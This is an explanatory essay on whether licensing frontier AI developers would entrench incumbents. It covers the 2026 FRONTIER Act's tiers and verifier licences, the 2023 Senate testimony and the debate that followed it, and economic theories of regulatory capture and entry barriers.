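# Would AI licensing protect incumbents? Entry barriers and regulatory capture

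## What is an AI licence, and what is the objection to it?

An AI licence is permission from a public authority to develop or release an AI system. Doing so without a licence is unlawful, and the authority can refuse or withdraw one. No American developer of general-purpose AI needs one today. The idea became prominent in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators that he favoured licensing. Critics have objected ever since that it would shield incumbents (firms already established in the market when a rule takes effect) from the startups, academics and open-source projects that might challenge them.

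The strength of that objection depends a good deal on the kind of rule, and people use "licensing" loosely for almost anything a developer has to do before or after releasing a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, is a useful example because it combines several of these kinds of rule. It would require some firms to get licences, but those firms are not AI developers.

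### Licences and their neighbours

When an activity requires a licence, it is illegal without one, and an official can refuse to grant it. When an activity only requires registration, it is illegal without registering, but an official cannot refuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model (roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without paying a fee and filing a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day. The official who receives the statement would have no power to reject a developer who fills it in truthfully and pays.

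Premarket approval can be refused, and it applies to a particular product, which nobody may sell or release until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. For example, a company generally needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell software that spots disease in medical scans. A licence can instead apply to the firm and cover everything it makes.

In certification, an outside body attests that a firm or product meets a stated standard. Companies can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, but they can trade without one. If a law made the certificate compulsory, it would work much like a licence issued by a non-government body. An audit examines what a firm has done. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own published safety rules, but a bad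 result would not by itself stop a release. Under liability, a developer needs no permission, and a court decides after the harm whether it must pay, as in the suit that Megan Garcia brought against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over her son's suicide.

Licensing often comes with a shift in the burden of proof. Ordinarily a regulator who wants to stop a product has to show that it is dangerous. When the burden shifts, the developer has to show that it is safe. This matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody can establish whether a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer may release it when the burden is on the regulator, but not when the burden is on the developer. Tests of AI models are still immature, so many such cases could arise, and a small developer might reasonably worry more about who carries the burden than about the licence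 itself. Licensing does not require this shift, however. An authority could issue licences by default and have to show danger whenever it refused one.

Most proposals also exempt most developers, usually by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (counted in arithmetic operations) above which legal duties apply. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Compute is an attractive test because developers can estimate it before training starts and it tracks cost and capability, though only roughly. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that better algorithms may let a developer reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, while the bill would let officials raise the threshold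 but never lower it. King would let them move it in either direction, or add high scores on benchmarks of dangerous capability as a second trigger. The one-way rule has a benefit for small developers, because officials could not lower the threshold to include them, although cheaper computing may lead some of them to exceed it anyway.

Any such scheme is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and modify them. If a regulator withdraws permission for a model that a company serves from its own computers, the company can switch it off, but nobody can recall published weights. Under the House bill, publishing weights can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report, and an emergency order against a model would extend to modified versions of it. The order would bind only the developer,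 its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not cover a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. A small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's published model might also become a frontier developer, because the operation count includes the original run, though the bill's text can be read either way.

### The objection, premise by premise

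Spelled out, the argument against licensing developers runs like this:

1. Complying with a licensing regime has large fixed costs.
2. Large developers shape the rules.
3. Smaller developers are therefore excluded or deterred.
4. The loss from their absence exceeds the gain in safety.

If all four hold, governments should not license AI developers, or at least not in the form proposed.

A fixed cost does not grow in proportion to the business. Lawyers, security staff, test reports and months of waiting for an answer cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. For example, a $5 million compliance bill is 10% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million, but 0.1% for a firm that takes in $5 billion. However, "large" in premise 1 has to mean large relative to a newcomer's other costs, and $5 million is a small barrier for a developer already spending a billion dollars on training.

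Premise 2 is about regulatory capture: regulation that the industry, by its own action, steers away from the public interest and towards its own. An incumbent might press for safety tests that match its existing practice. It might also ask for grandfathering, which exempts existing firms or products from a requirement that newcomers must meet. The FRONTIER Act has no grandfather clause, though its timetable leans slightly that way. A developer that already counts as large when the bill becomes law would have a year to publish its safety framework and commission its first audit. One that grows into the category later would have 90 days. (It could see the threshold coming, so the disadvantage is probably small.)

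Regulators are also easier to influence when a licensing test is discretionary, leaving them to judge each case, than when it is a fixed rule that applies predictably. The 10^26 threshold is a fixed rule, but the bill's standard of "acceptable" risk mitigation is highly discretionary, because the regulator must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Premise 3 covers both exclusion and deterrence. Excluded firms leave a record, because they applied and failed, or closed down citing the cost. But a startup that no investor would fund because of the rules never files an application, so deterrence mostly goes unrecorded. This makes the premise hard to test and gives both sides some freedom to assert what they like.

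Showing that licensing reduces competition doesn't settle the matter, though critics often stop there. Someone who thinks a badly handled frontier model could kill thousands of people can accept the first three premises and still want licences, because they think the gain in safety justifies having fewer competitors. Premise 4 requires an estimate of both the safety gain and the loss of competition. Capture matters a second time here, because if incumbents have written rules that do little for safety, there is hardly any gain to set against the loss, and premise 4 becomes easy to defend.

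This argument makes two claims, which people tend to conflate even though either can be true without the other. The moat claim is about costs and rests on premise 1. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out of a market, and here regulation creates that advantage. The capture claim is about influence and rests on premise 2.

Entry barriers and regulatory capture can each occur without the other. A regulator that no company has ever swayed might require expensive tests from every developer, despite furious opposition from the biggest ones. If the biggest developers pay for the tests and several small ones give up, the licence has created an entry barrier without capture. In a different case, the biggest developers could persuade the regulator to license anyone who fills in a short form. The regulator would then be captured, but the harm would fall on the people the rule was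 supposed to protect, not on competitors. Evidence of one problem is therefore not evidence of the other. Heavy lobbying does not show that compliance is expensive, nor do high compliance costs show that anyone lobbied for them. The remedies also differ, because exemptions or subsidies can lower costs but do not stop a regulator from listening mainly to three companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their earlier discussion draft, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. According to King, more than 200 state legislators protested that draft in a letter because it would have overridden many state AI laws. The new bill is narrower. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

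| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; register and pay a fee |
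| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The dollar figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, so $50 million in revenue averages about $17 million a year. A developer must meet both tests to enter a tier. King considers this a loophole, because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still stay out of the top tier.

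Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the incumbency objection in a statement that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups. That is fair for the audit and the verifier, but not quite true of the bottom tier, which sets no minimum size for developers. A university or young company that trained a model above the threshold would owe the same public reports as Google, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it failed to comply.

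The bill would license only the verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that assess whether an AI developer's safety practices are adequate. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence" from the AI industry and that every part of the plan is good enough. Here the burden of proof is on the applicant. An IVO could also bear that burden after it is licensed. If a model it verified fell short, it would lose its licence unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

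The developer faces nothing comparable. When an IVO finds a weakness, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has fourteen days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. An unfavourable opinion does not block a release, and the bill does not require a favourable one. Under the FRONTIER Act, then, the first premise of the objection applies to developers only in a weakened form, through the cost of reports, audits and fees. It applies fully to would-be verifiers, who could be shut out of their market by the cost or difficulty of getting licensed. The drafters seem to have noticed this, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on barriers to entry among IVOs and on their independence.

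The bill's closest equivalent to a developer licence is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, whatever the developer's size, after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a fresh finding. The government could therefore halt a developer's work, as it could by revoking a licence, but the developer would not have needed its permission to start. The burden of proof would fall on the government, as it ordinarily does,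 because the Secretary must show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order.

The bill would also block one route to developer licences. States could no longer impose new rules, aimed at reducing catastrophic risk, that make certification, registration "or other approval" a condition of building or releasing a model. The *Section-by-SectionUmmary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of statute this clause is aimed at. None of the three is mainly a licensing law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes them as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

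The bill has made little progress in Congress. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) showed no action up to early September beyond its referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction. In August a sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee stage to begin in September and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date. On 16 September he said that a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, probably this one, might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A separate group of House members then announced plans for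 their own bill, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs publicised on 19 November (2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act therefore appears to be still in committee, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January.

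## Who called for AI licensing in 2023, and who objected?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the US government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Senators were used to technology executives who resisted regulation, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

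### What Altman asked for

In the written version of his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above some threshold of capability. This was a fairly mild proposal, since the government could choose registration, the weaker of the two.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Altman went further under questioning. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and outside experts would audit the results. His proposal combined a developer's licence with premarket approval.

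Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman said the amount of training compute would be the easiest test, though the threshold might have to go up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities but thought it would be harder to write. His off-the-cuff examples were a model that can influence what people believe or do and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The first is much broader than the second. Chatbots could arguably already influence beliefs in 2023, so a regulator who applied the first example literally might have required licenses for much of the industry.

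Altman told Ossoff that he did not want to stop startups, individual researchers or open-source developers, who could work under a different framework. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman named a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He did not promise small developers complete freedom, because he thought a smaller model could still cause great harm. He also did not want licences for the models of the day. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), which might take a long time to arrive.

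Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman and raised the incumbency objection within minutes of Altman's answer to Welch. He warned of regulatory capture, saying the government might appear to act while burdening "the little players" so heavily that only the big ones could cope. Marcus did not oppose licensing, and he wanted a review like the one for new drugs, in which the developer has to make the case that a product is safe.

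Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was more sceptical. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Christina Montgomery of IBM didn't want a new agency either. She preferred rules for particular uses of AI, although she acknowledged that some tools might need a licence. But at least four senators supported a federal AI agency that day, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

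### Three more proposals

Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, endorsed Altman's call in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI*. Microsoft had built the supercomputer that OpenAI used to develop its models. It wanted two kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or deploy a "highly capable" model, and might have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and submit the model to outside testing. The operator of the data centre where such a model was tested or deployed would need the other, which would depend on cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls.

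The data centre licence is the more unusual idea, and Microsoft was well placed to get one. The blueprint said that developers would have several vendors to choose from and could also run their own licensed facilities. Even so, a new cloud company hoping to serve the leading developers would have needed permission to enter a market where Microsoft was already established. On model licences, Microsoft gave much the same assurance as Altman, that the target was a small number of very advanced systems and not the "rich ecosystem" of others. It also offered to help governments set the threshold and write the licence conditions. Governments needed that expertise, but critics of capture worry about prospective licensees helping to write the terms of their own licences.

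*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, discussed the idea in much more detail. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and think tanks. They discussed licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary certification and ordinary enforcement by a regulator. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and would get it by showing that it met safety standards. They also saw a case for licensing development itself, because thieves might steal a model before its release and because companies use new models internally before then.

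They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and would have kept licences for activities where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They also warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that regulators who rely on industry for expertise could become biased towards it. They briefly suggested two sensible remedies: subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies they had overseen.

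Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law in September. According to Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. Strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff were meant to limit capture. The outline also gave injured people a right to sue, which Hawley had wanted, though in May he had doubted this kind of agency. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the outline "a strong and positive step". *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed.

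The four proposals differ on whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have needed a licence. Altman had more dangerous models in mind, as did Anderljung and colleagues. Microsoft used GPT-4 to illustrate what a highly capable model can do, but left the threshold for later. The senators named GPT-4 as a model that would need a licence. They also set no minimum size for a developer, so their proposal could have covered a small firm that makes facial recognition software, even though such a firm may be nowhere near the frontier. The claim that the 2023 proposals would have spared startups is therefore fair for the other three, at least as their proponents described them, but not for the senators' proposal, the only one from legislators.

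### The objections

Many critics made Marcus's point more bluntly. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared a licence to train models with a licence to write code, and said it would concentrate power further. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, worried about concentrated power in society as well as in the market. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor in AI startups, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Ng and LeCun focused more on why companies wanted regulation than on what a licence would do.

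Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), made a fuller argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. But the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, would cost less than $1 million to train. (The hourly prices they give imply about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes the low end or a bulk discount.) As costs fall, the government would have to monitor more people. They conceded that a compute threshold might be more practical, but said it would help for a few years at most.

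This seems right about any fixed level of capability, but it doesn't follow that frontier models will become cheap to train. If officials raised the threshold as the best models improved, few developers would cross it and monitoring them would stay manageable. However, models just below the new threshold would be as dangerous as those the government used to license. Supporters of licensing could reply that a few years' delay is still worth having if people use the time to build defences. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of the objection, writing that if millions of people could train frontier models, more effort should perhaps go into regulating how people use them and protecting against dangerous uses.

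Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would increase concentration, which would create its own risks. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, one applicant may be rejected everywhere. This argument is in some tension with their claim that licensing could not be enforced, since an unenforceable law should not keep competitors out. Both could be true if startups with investors and lawyers obeyed the law while criminal groups ignored it. The country would then lose competition without gaining much safety. They added that lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", but until a rule results it is better described as an attempt at capture.

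Others objected because they wanted to protect openness in AI. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement at the end of October 2023, on the eve of an international AI safety summit in Britain. Its signatories, who included LeCun and Ng, accepted that open models carry risks, but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that the wrong regulation could concentrate power. The statement defended openness in general more than it opposed licensing in particular, but it conflicted with the aims of some licensing supporters, who wanted to restrict the most capable open models. Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organisation RAND, wanted a licensing regime under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

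Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, feared that licensing would become a box-ticking exercise in which a company could get its licence, carry on as before and face no liability when its systems did harm. This worry is serious if a licence shields its holder from lawsuits, but a licence does not have to do so, and under the Blumenthal-Hawley outline a company could have needed a licence and still been sued. Marcus had already told Hawley that lawsuits alone would be too slow, since a case can take a decade. Anderljung and colleagues went further and said they wanted to regulate only models whose harms could be so serious that remedies afterwards would be insufficient.

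Writers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and at the libertarian magazine *Reason* stressed the cost to startups. Supporters answered mainly that licensing would apply only above a compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 operations as an example, the same number that later appeared in the FRONTIER Act, and argued that compute is so expensive that a developer who uses a lot of it can probably afford to comply. This is a good answer for firms far below the threshold, but it is less reassuring to a startup that is raising money to cross it or that expects regulators to widen their reach. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the second risk, writing that regulators who kept a list of dangerous capabilities might define them more broadly over time and so overburden developers.

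Some also doubted that a single agency was a good idea. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) argued that AI touches so many fields that a "super-regulator" would overlap or conflict with existing agencies. It favoured incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight. Either would give the government more information about the risks without requiring it to grow much. Montgomery had made a similar point about existing regulators at the May hearing.

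Tom Wheeler was a partial exception, because he disliked licences but wanted a dedicated regulator. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that the licensing he saw there was anti-competitive and enriched incumbents, who used their economic power to weaken the duties attached to their licences. He also thought that licensing only the largest models would miss the many free ones that people could modify for fraud or worse. He called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because it also included safety standards and a regulator to enforce them.

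Wheeler's model for those standards was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that emitted a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC limits on interference. The FCC didn't care how the toy worked, as long as it stayed within the limits. This is closer to a licence than Wheeler suggests, if a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell. But any number of toymakers can meet an interference standard, while only so many stations can share a frequency. Wheeler's experience with spectrum is therefore more relevant to licences that ration something scarce than to licences open to anyone who qualifies, and none of the 2023 proposals capped the number of AI developers. His alternative would also burden small firms, because he wanted the standards to apply to every provider of AI, including those that a threshold would exempt.

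### Whether motive matters

Much of the argument in 2023 was about sincerity. OpenAI and Microsoft stood to gain if licensing kept rivals out, as critics reasonably pointed out. But several critics had their own interests. Meta was giving away its Llama models, Hugging Face's business depended on open models, and Ng invested in startups. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to it. Licensing also had supporters who weren't incumbents. Marcus and Matheny supported it, and the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that a new body might be needed to "license AI software".

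A proposal can be good even if its backers have a selfish motive. A company that makes sprinklers will profit from a fire code that requires them, but the sprinklers will still put out fires. Whether AI licensing would exclude small developers depends on where the threshold falls, what compliance costs and who can change the rules, not on Altman's motives. Motives do matter in deciding how far to trust claims that outsiders can't check, such as a company's account of how dangerous its unreleased models are or how expensive its tests have to be. They are also a reason not to let the companies write the licence conditions. Readers who are suspicious of Microsoft's blueprint should probably discount the company's offer to help define the threshold, but they still have to consider whether a threshold is a good idea.

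### Altman in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, alongside Brad Smith and two other technology executives. He said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead, and that the country should stick with what had long worked for it and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier, when he had proposed an agency to license and audit AI models. OpenAI had also opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

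The reversal is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2023. He had wanted licences for later, more powerful systems, and by 2025 OpenAI's models were well beyond GPT-4, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing should have become stronger. He had also mentioned the danger of slowing American industry and helping China in 2023, and may have come to give it more weight. The political mood in Washington had also turned against regulation. The change doesn't fit the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument very well either, because a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors in 2023 had more of them to keep out by 2025. OpenAI may have come to expect that approval would be a greater burden on it than on its rivals, especially those abroad.

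## Why would regulated firms want entry rules, and when do they get them?

Most companies resist regulation because it costs them money, so when a company asks for it, people may suspect that it expects to gain. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to work out when companies would gain from regulation. They mostly wrote about oil, transport and the professions, but their theories help show which details of an AI licence would make it valuable to a company like OpenAI and which would make it a nuisance.

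### Why ask for entry rules instead of money?

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry has reason to seek limits on entry rather than cash subsidies, because keeping newcomers out makes the gains last. A subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share until little remains for the firms that lobbied for it. Around 1970, limits on oil imports were costing American consumers at least $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, and used this argument to explain why it hadn't sought the cash instead. He proposed that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry, and cited the federal airline regulator, which had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

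He also claimed more broadly that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people now treat his article as the main source of the idea.

Voters would presumably reject such a rule if they looked at it closely. Stigler thought that few do, because each voter loses only a little and would have to spend more than that to learn about the rule and fight it, while each firm may gain millions. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and gets little thanks from anyone else. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to technology law and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

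Stigler's evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways made long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A public-spirited official would also have considered the roads. Stigler then tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier. The statistically significant results fit his theory, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called them "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, which the University of Chicago's Stigler Center publishes, listed the article's weaknesses on its fiftieth anniversary, starting with the charge that Stigler overclaimed.

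He also described conditions under which an industry gets less than it wants, and several apply to AI. States were less likely to license occupations that work mainly for businesses, which have both a reason to object to higher fees and the means to do so. Many buyers of AI models are large companies in the same position. Firms also find it hard to profit from regulation that covers only part of a market. If an American licence made domestic models more expensive, customers could switch to the models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives away, unless the law kept those out too.

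Small firms also have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government shared out the oil import quotas, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Most of the 2023 licensing proposals included promises to spare startups, which fits this pattern fairly well and counts against the view that the biggest firms always write the rules.

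### Regulators who also need consumers

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the theory less one-sided in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). The regulator in his model wants political support from producers, who give more when profits rise, and from consumers, who give less when prices rise. This regulator would therefore not let an industry charge the full monopoly price.

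For example, suppose customers would buy 100 units if the price equalled the cost of making them, and one unit fewer for every dollar above that. A monopolist would charge $50 over cost and earn a profit of $2,500. Cutting that price by $5 would cost the monopolist only $25 and save customers about $262. Raising the price from cost to $5 above it would earn the industry $475 and cost customers about $488. A regulator who hears more from producers than from consumers might well allow that increase, but would stop short of the monopoly price. Incumbents should therefore expect partial protection, and less of it when the public is paying attention.

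Peltzman later added that a rule can do more good than harm and still favour large firms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), his examples were the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs drove out many smaller banks. Both rules could have favoured large firms even if the industry had not influenced them.

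### What a licence is worth to an incumbent

Now suppose that several firms compete in the same market by choosing how much to produce, and that each pays $100 to enter. In the Cournot model, the standard model of this kind of competition, n firms each sell 100/(n+1) units at a price 100/(n+1) dollars above unit cost. Each firm therefore earns (100/(n+1))² dollars before its entry cost. With nine firms, each earns $100 and just breaks even. A tenth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to about $83, less than the entry cost, so it stays out.

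A $300 licence raises the total cost of entry to $400. Only four firms can now cover that cost, because with a fifth, each would make a profit of only about $278. The margin doubles from $10 to $20, and customers lose $850 through higher prices and purchases they no longer make. The effect on incumbents depends on whether they also have to pay for the licence.

| Rule | Firms | Margin | Profit before fixed costs | Each incumbent keeps |
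|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 9 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| $300 licence, four incumbents exempt | 4 | $20 | $400 | $300 |
| $300 licence, everyone pays | 4 | $20 | $400 | $0 |
| $200 licence, everyone pays | 4 | $20 | $400 | $100 |

If the law grandfathers four firms already in the market, each keeps $300 and no newcomer can afford to join them. If those four have to buy the licence too, they keep nothing, just as they would have if the market had filled up to nine firms. If all nine had entered before the law passed and were exempt, the licence would change nothing. An incumbent's gain therefore depends mainly on who is exempt, and grandfathering is worth most to the leaders of a young industry that others are about to join.

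However, incumbents can sometimes gain without an exemption. A $200 licence also leaves room for only four firms, each keeping $100 after paying it. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that surviving firms can gain this way in a wide range of models, because each departure raises their profits by more than the one before. In this market, a licence costing slightly more than $1,011 would leave a single firm with a profit of about $1,389. But a firm must be confident that it will survive. The paper assumes that one well-placed firm can raise everyone's costs, and that its rivals take this as a sign that it means to stay. A rich AI developer with a compliance department might be in that position, but a company that is losing money and has richer competitors might not.

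The example is deliberately extreme, since the licence costs two or three times as much as entering the market. A $5 licence would remove one firm, and only because the ninth was exactly breaking even. The model also assumes that the firms are identical and that the licence has no safety benefit.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A rule that applies to every firm can still favour one that can comply more cheaply than its rivals. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that increasing competitors' costs is less risky for a large firm than predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until competitors give up. The large firm need not lose money first, and it can profit even if its rivals survive. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals but costs the large firm almost nothing.

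They worked out when the strategy pays for a dominant firm facing many small rivals. The rule raises the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. This holds when

(rise in its average cost) ÷ (rise in rivals' marginal cost) < 1 / (1 + d/(r × s))

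where d measures how strongly customers respond to price, s how strongly the rivals' output does, and r is the rivals' share of sales. If d equals s and the rivals have half the market, the right-hand side is one third. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' marginal cost therefore benefits the dominant firm if it adds less than $1 to its own average cost. The more readily customers stop buying, the bigger the firm's cost advantage has to be.

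An AI safety test modelled on one developer's existing practice could meet this condition, because that developer's costs would barely rise. But the theory shows only that a firm could gain this way. Coate and Kleit, writing for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that the facts of two well-known antitrust cases did not fit the theory, and judged its practical uses "extremely limited". Regulation may work better than a private scheme because the government enforces it, but that still has to be shown case by case.

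### Allies and channels

Bruce Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that some companies were afraid he might get rid of the costly rules they had to follow. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Yandle added that regulators have their own reasons to prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong.

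The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and leading developers to the bootleggers. It argues that incumbents have a motive to seek entry rules because the market is so competitive: five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This is plausible, but the analogy is loose. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing laws by breaking them, whereas a licensed AI company would have to obey the rules. The closest match to a bootlegger would be a grandfathered developer, or a foreign one beyond the law's reach. R Street says such a coalition has the same result as direct industry lobbying, but that seems too strong, because sincere advocates may insist on costs the companies would never have chosen.

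Firms also need some way to influence officials. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews models of several methods, including the use of information and career incentives. A regulator usually knows less about a firm's technology than the firm does, so the firm can choose what to reveal. The firm can also offer officials well-paid jobs later. De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that this may work better than a bribe, because everyone can see that the firm rewards friendly officials and nobody has to make an explicit deal. Firms can make campaign contributions too. Officials may also come to share the industry's view of the world, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

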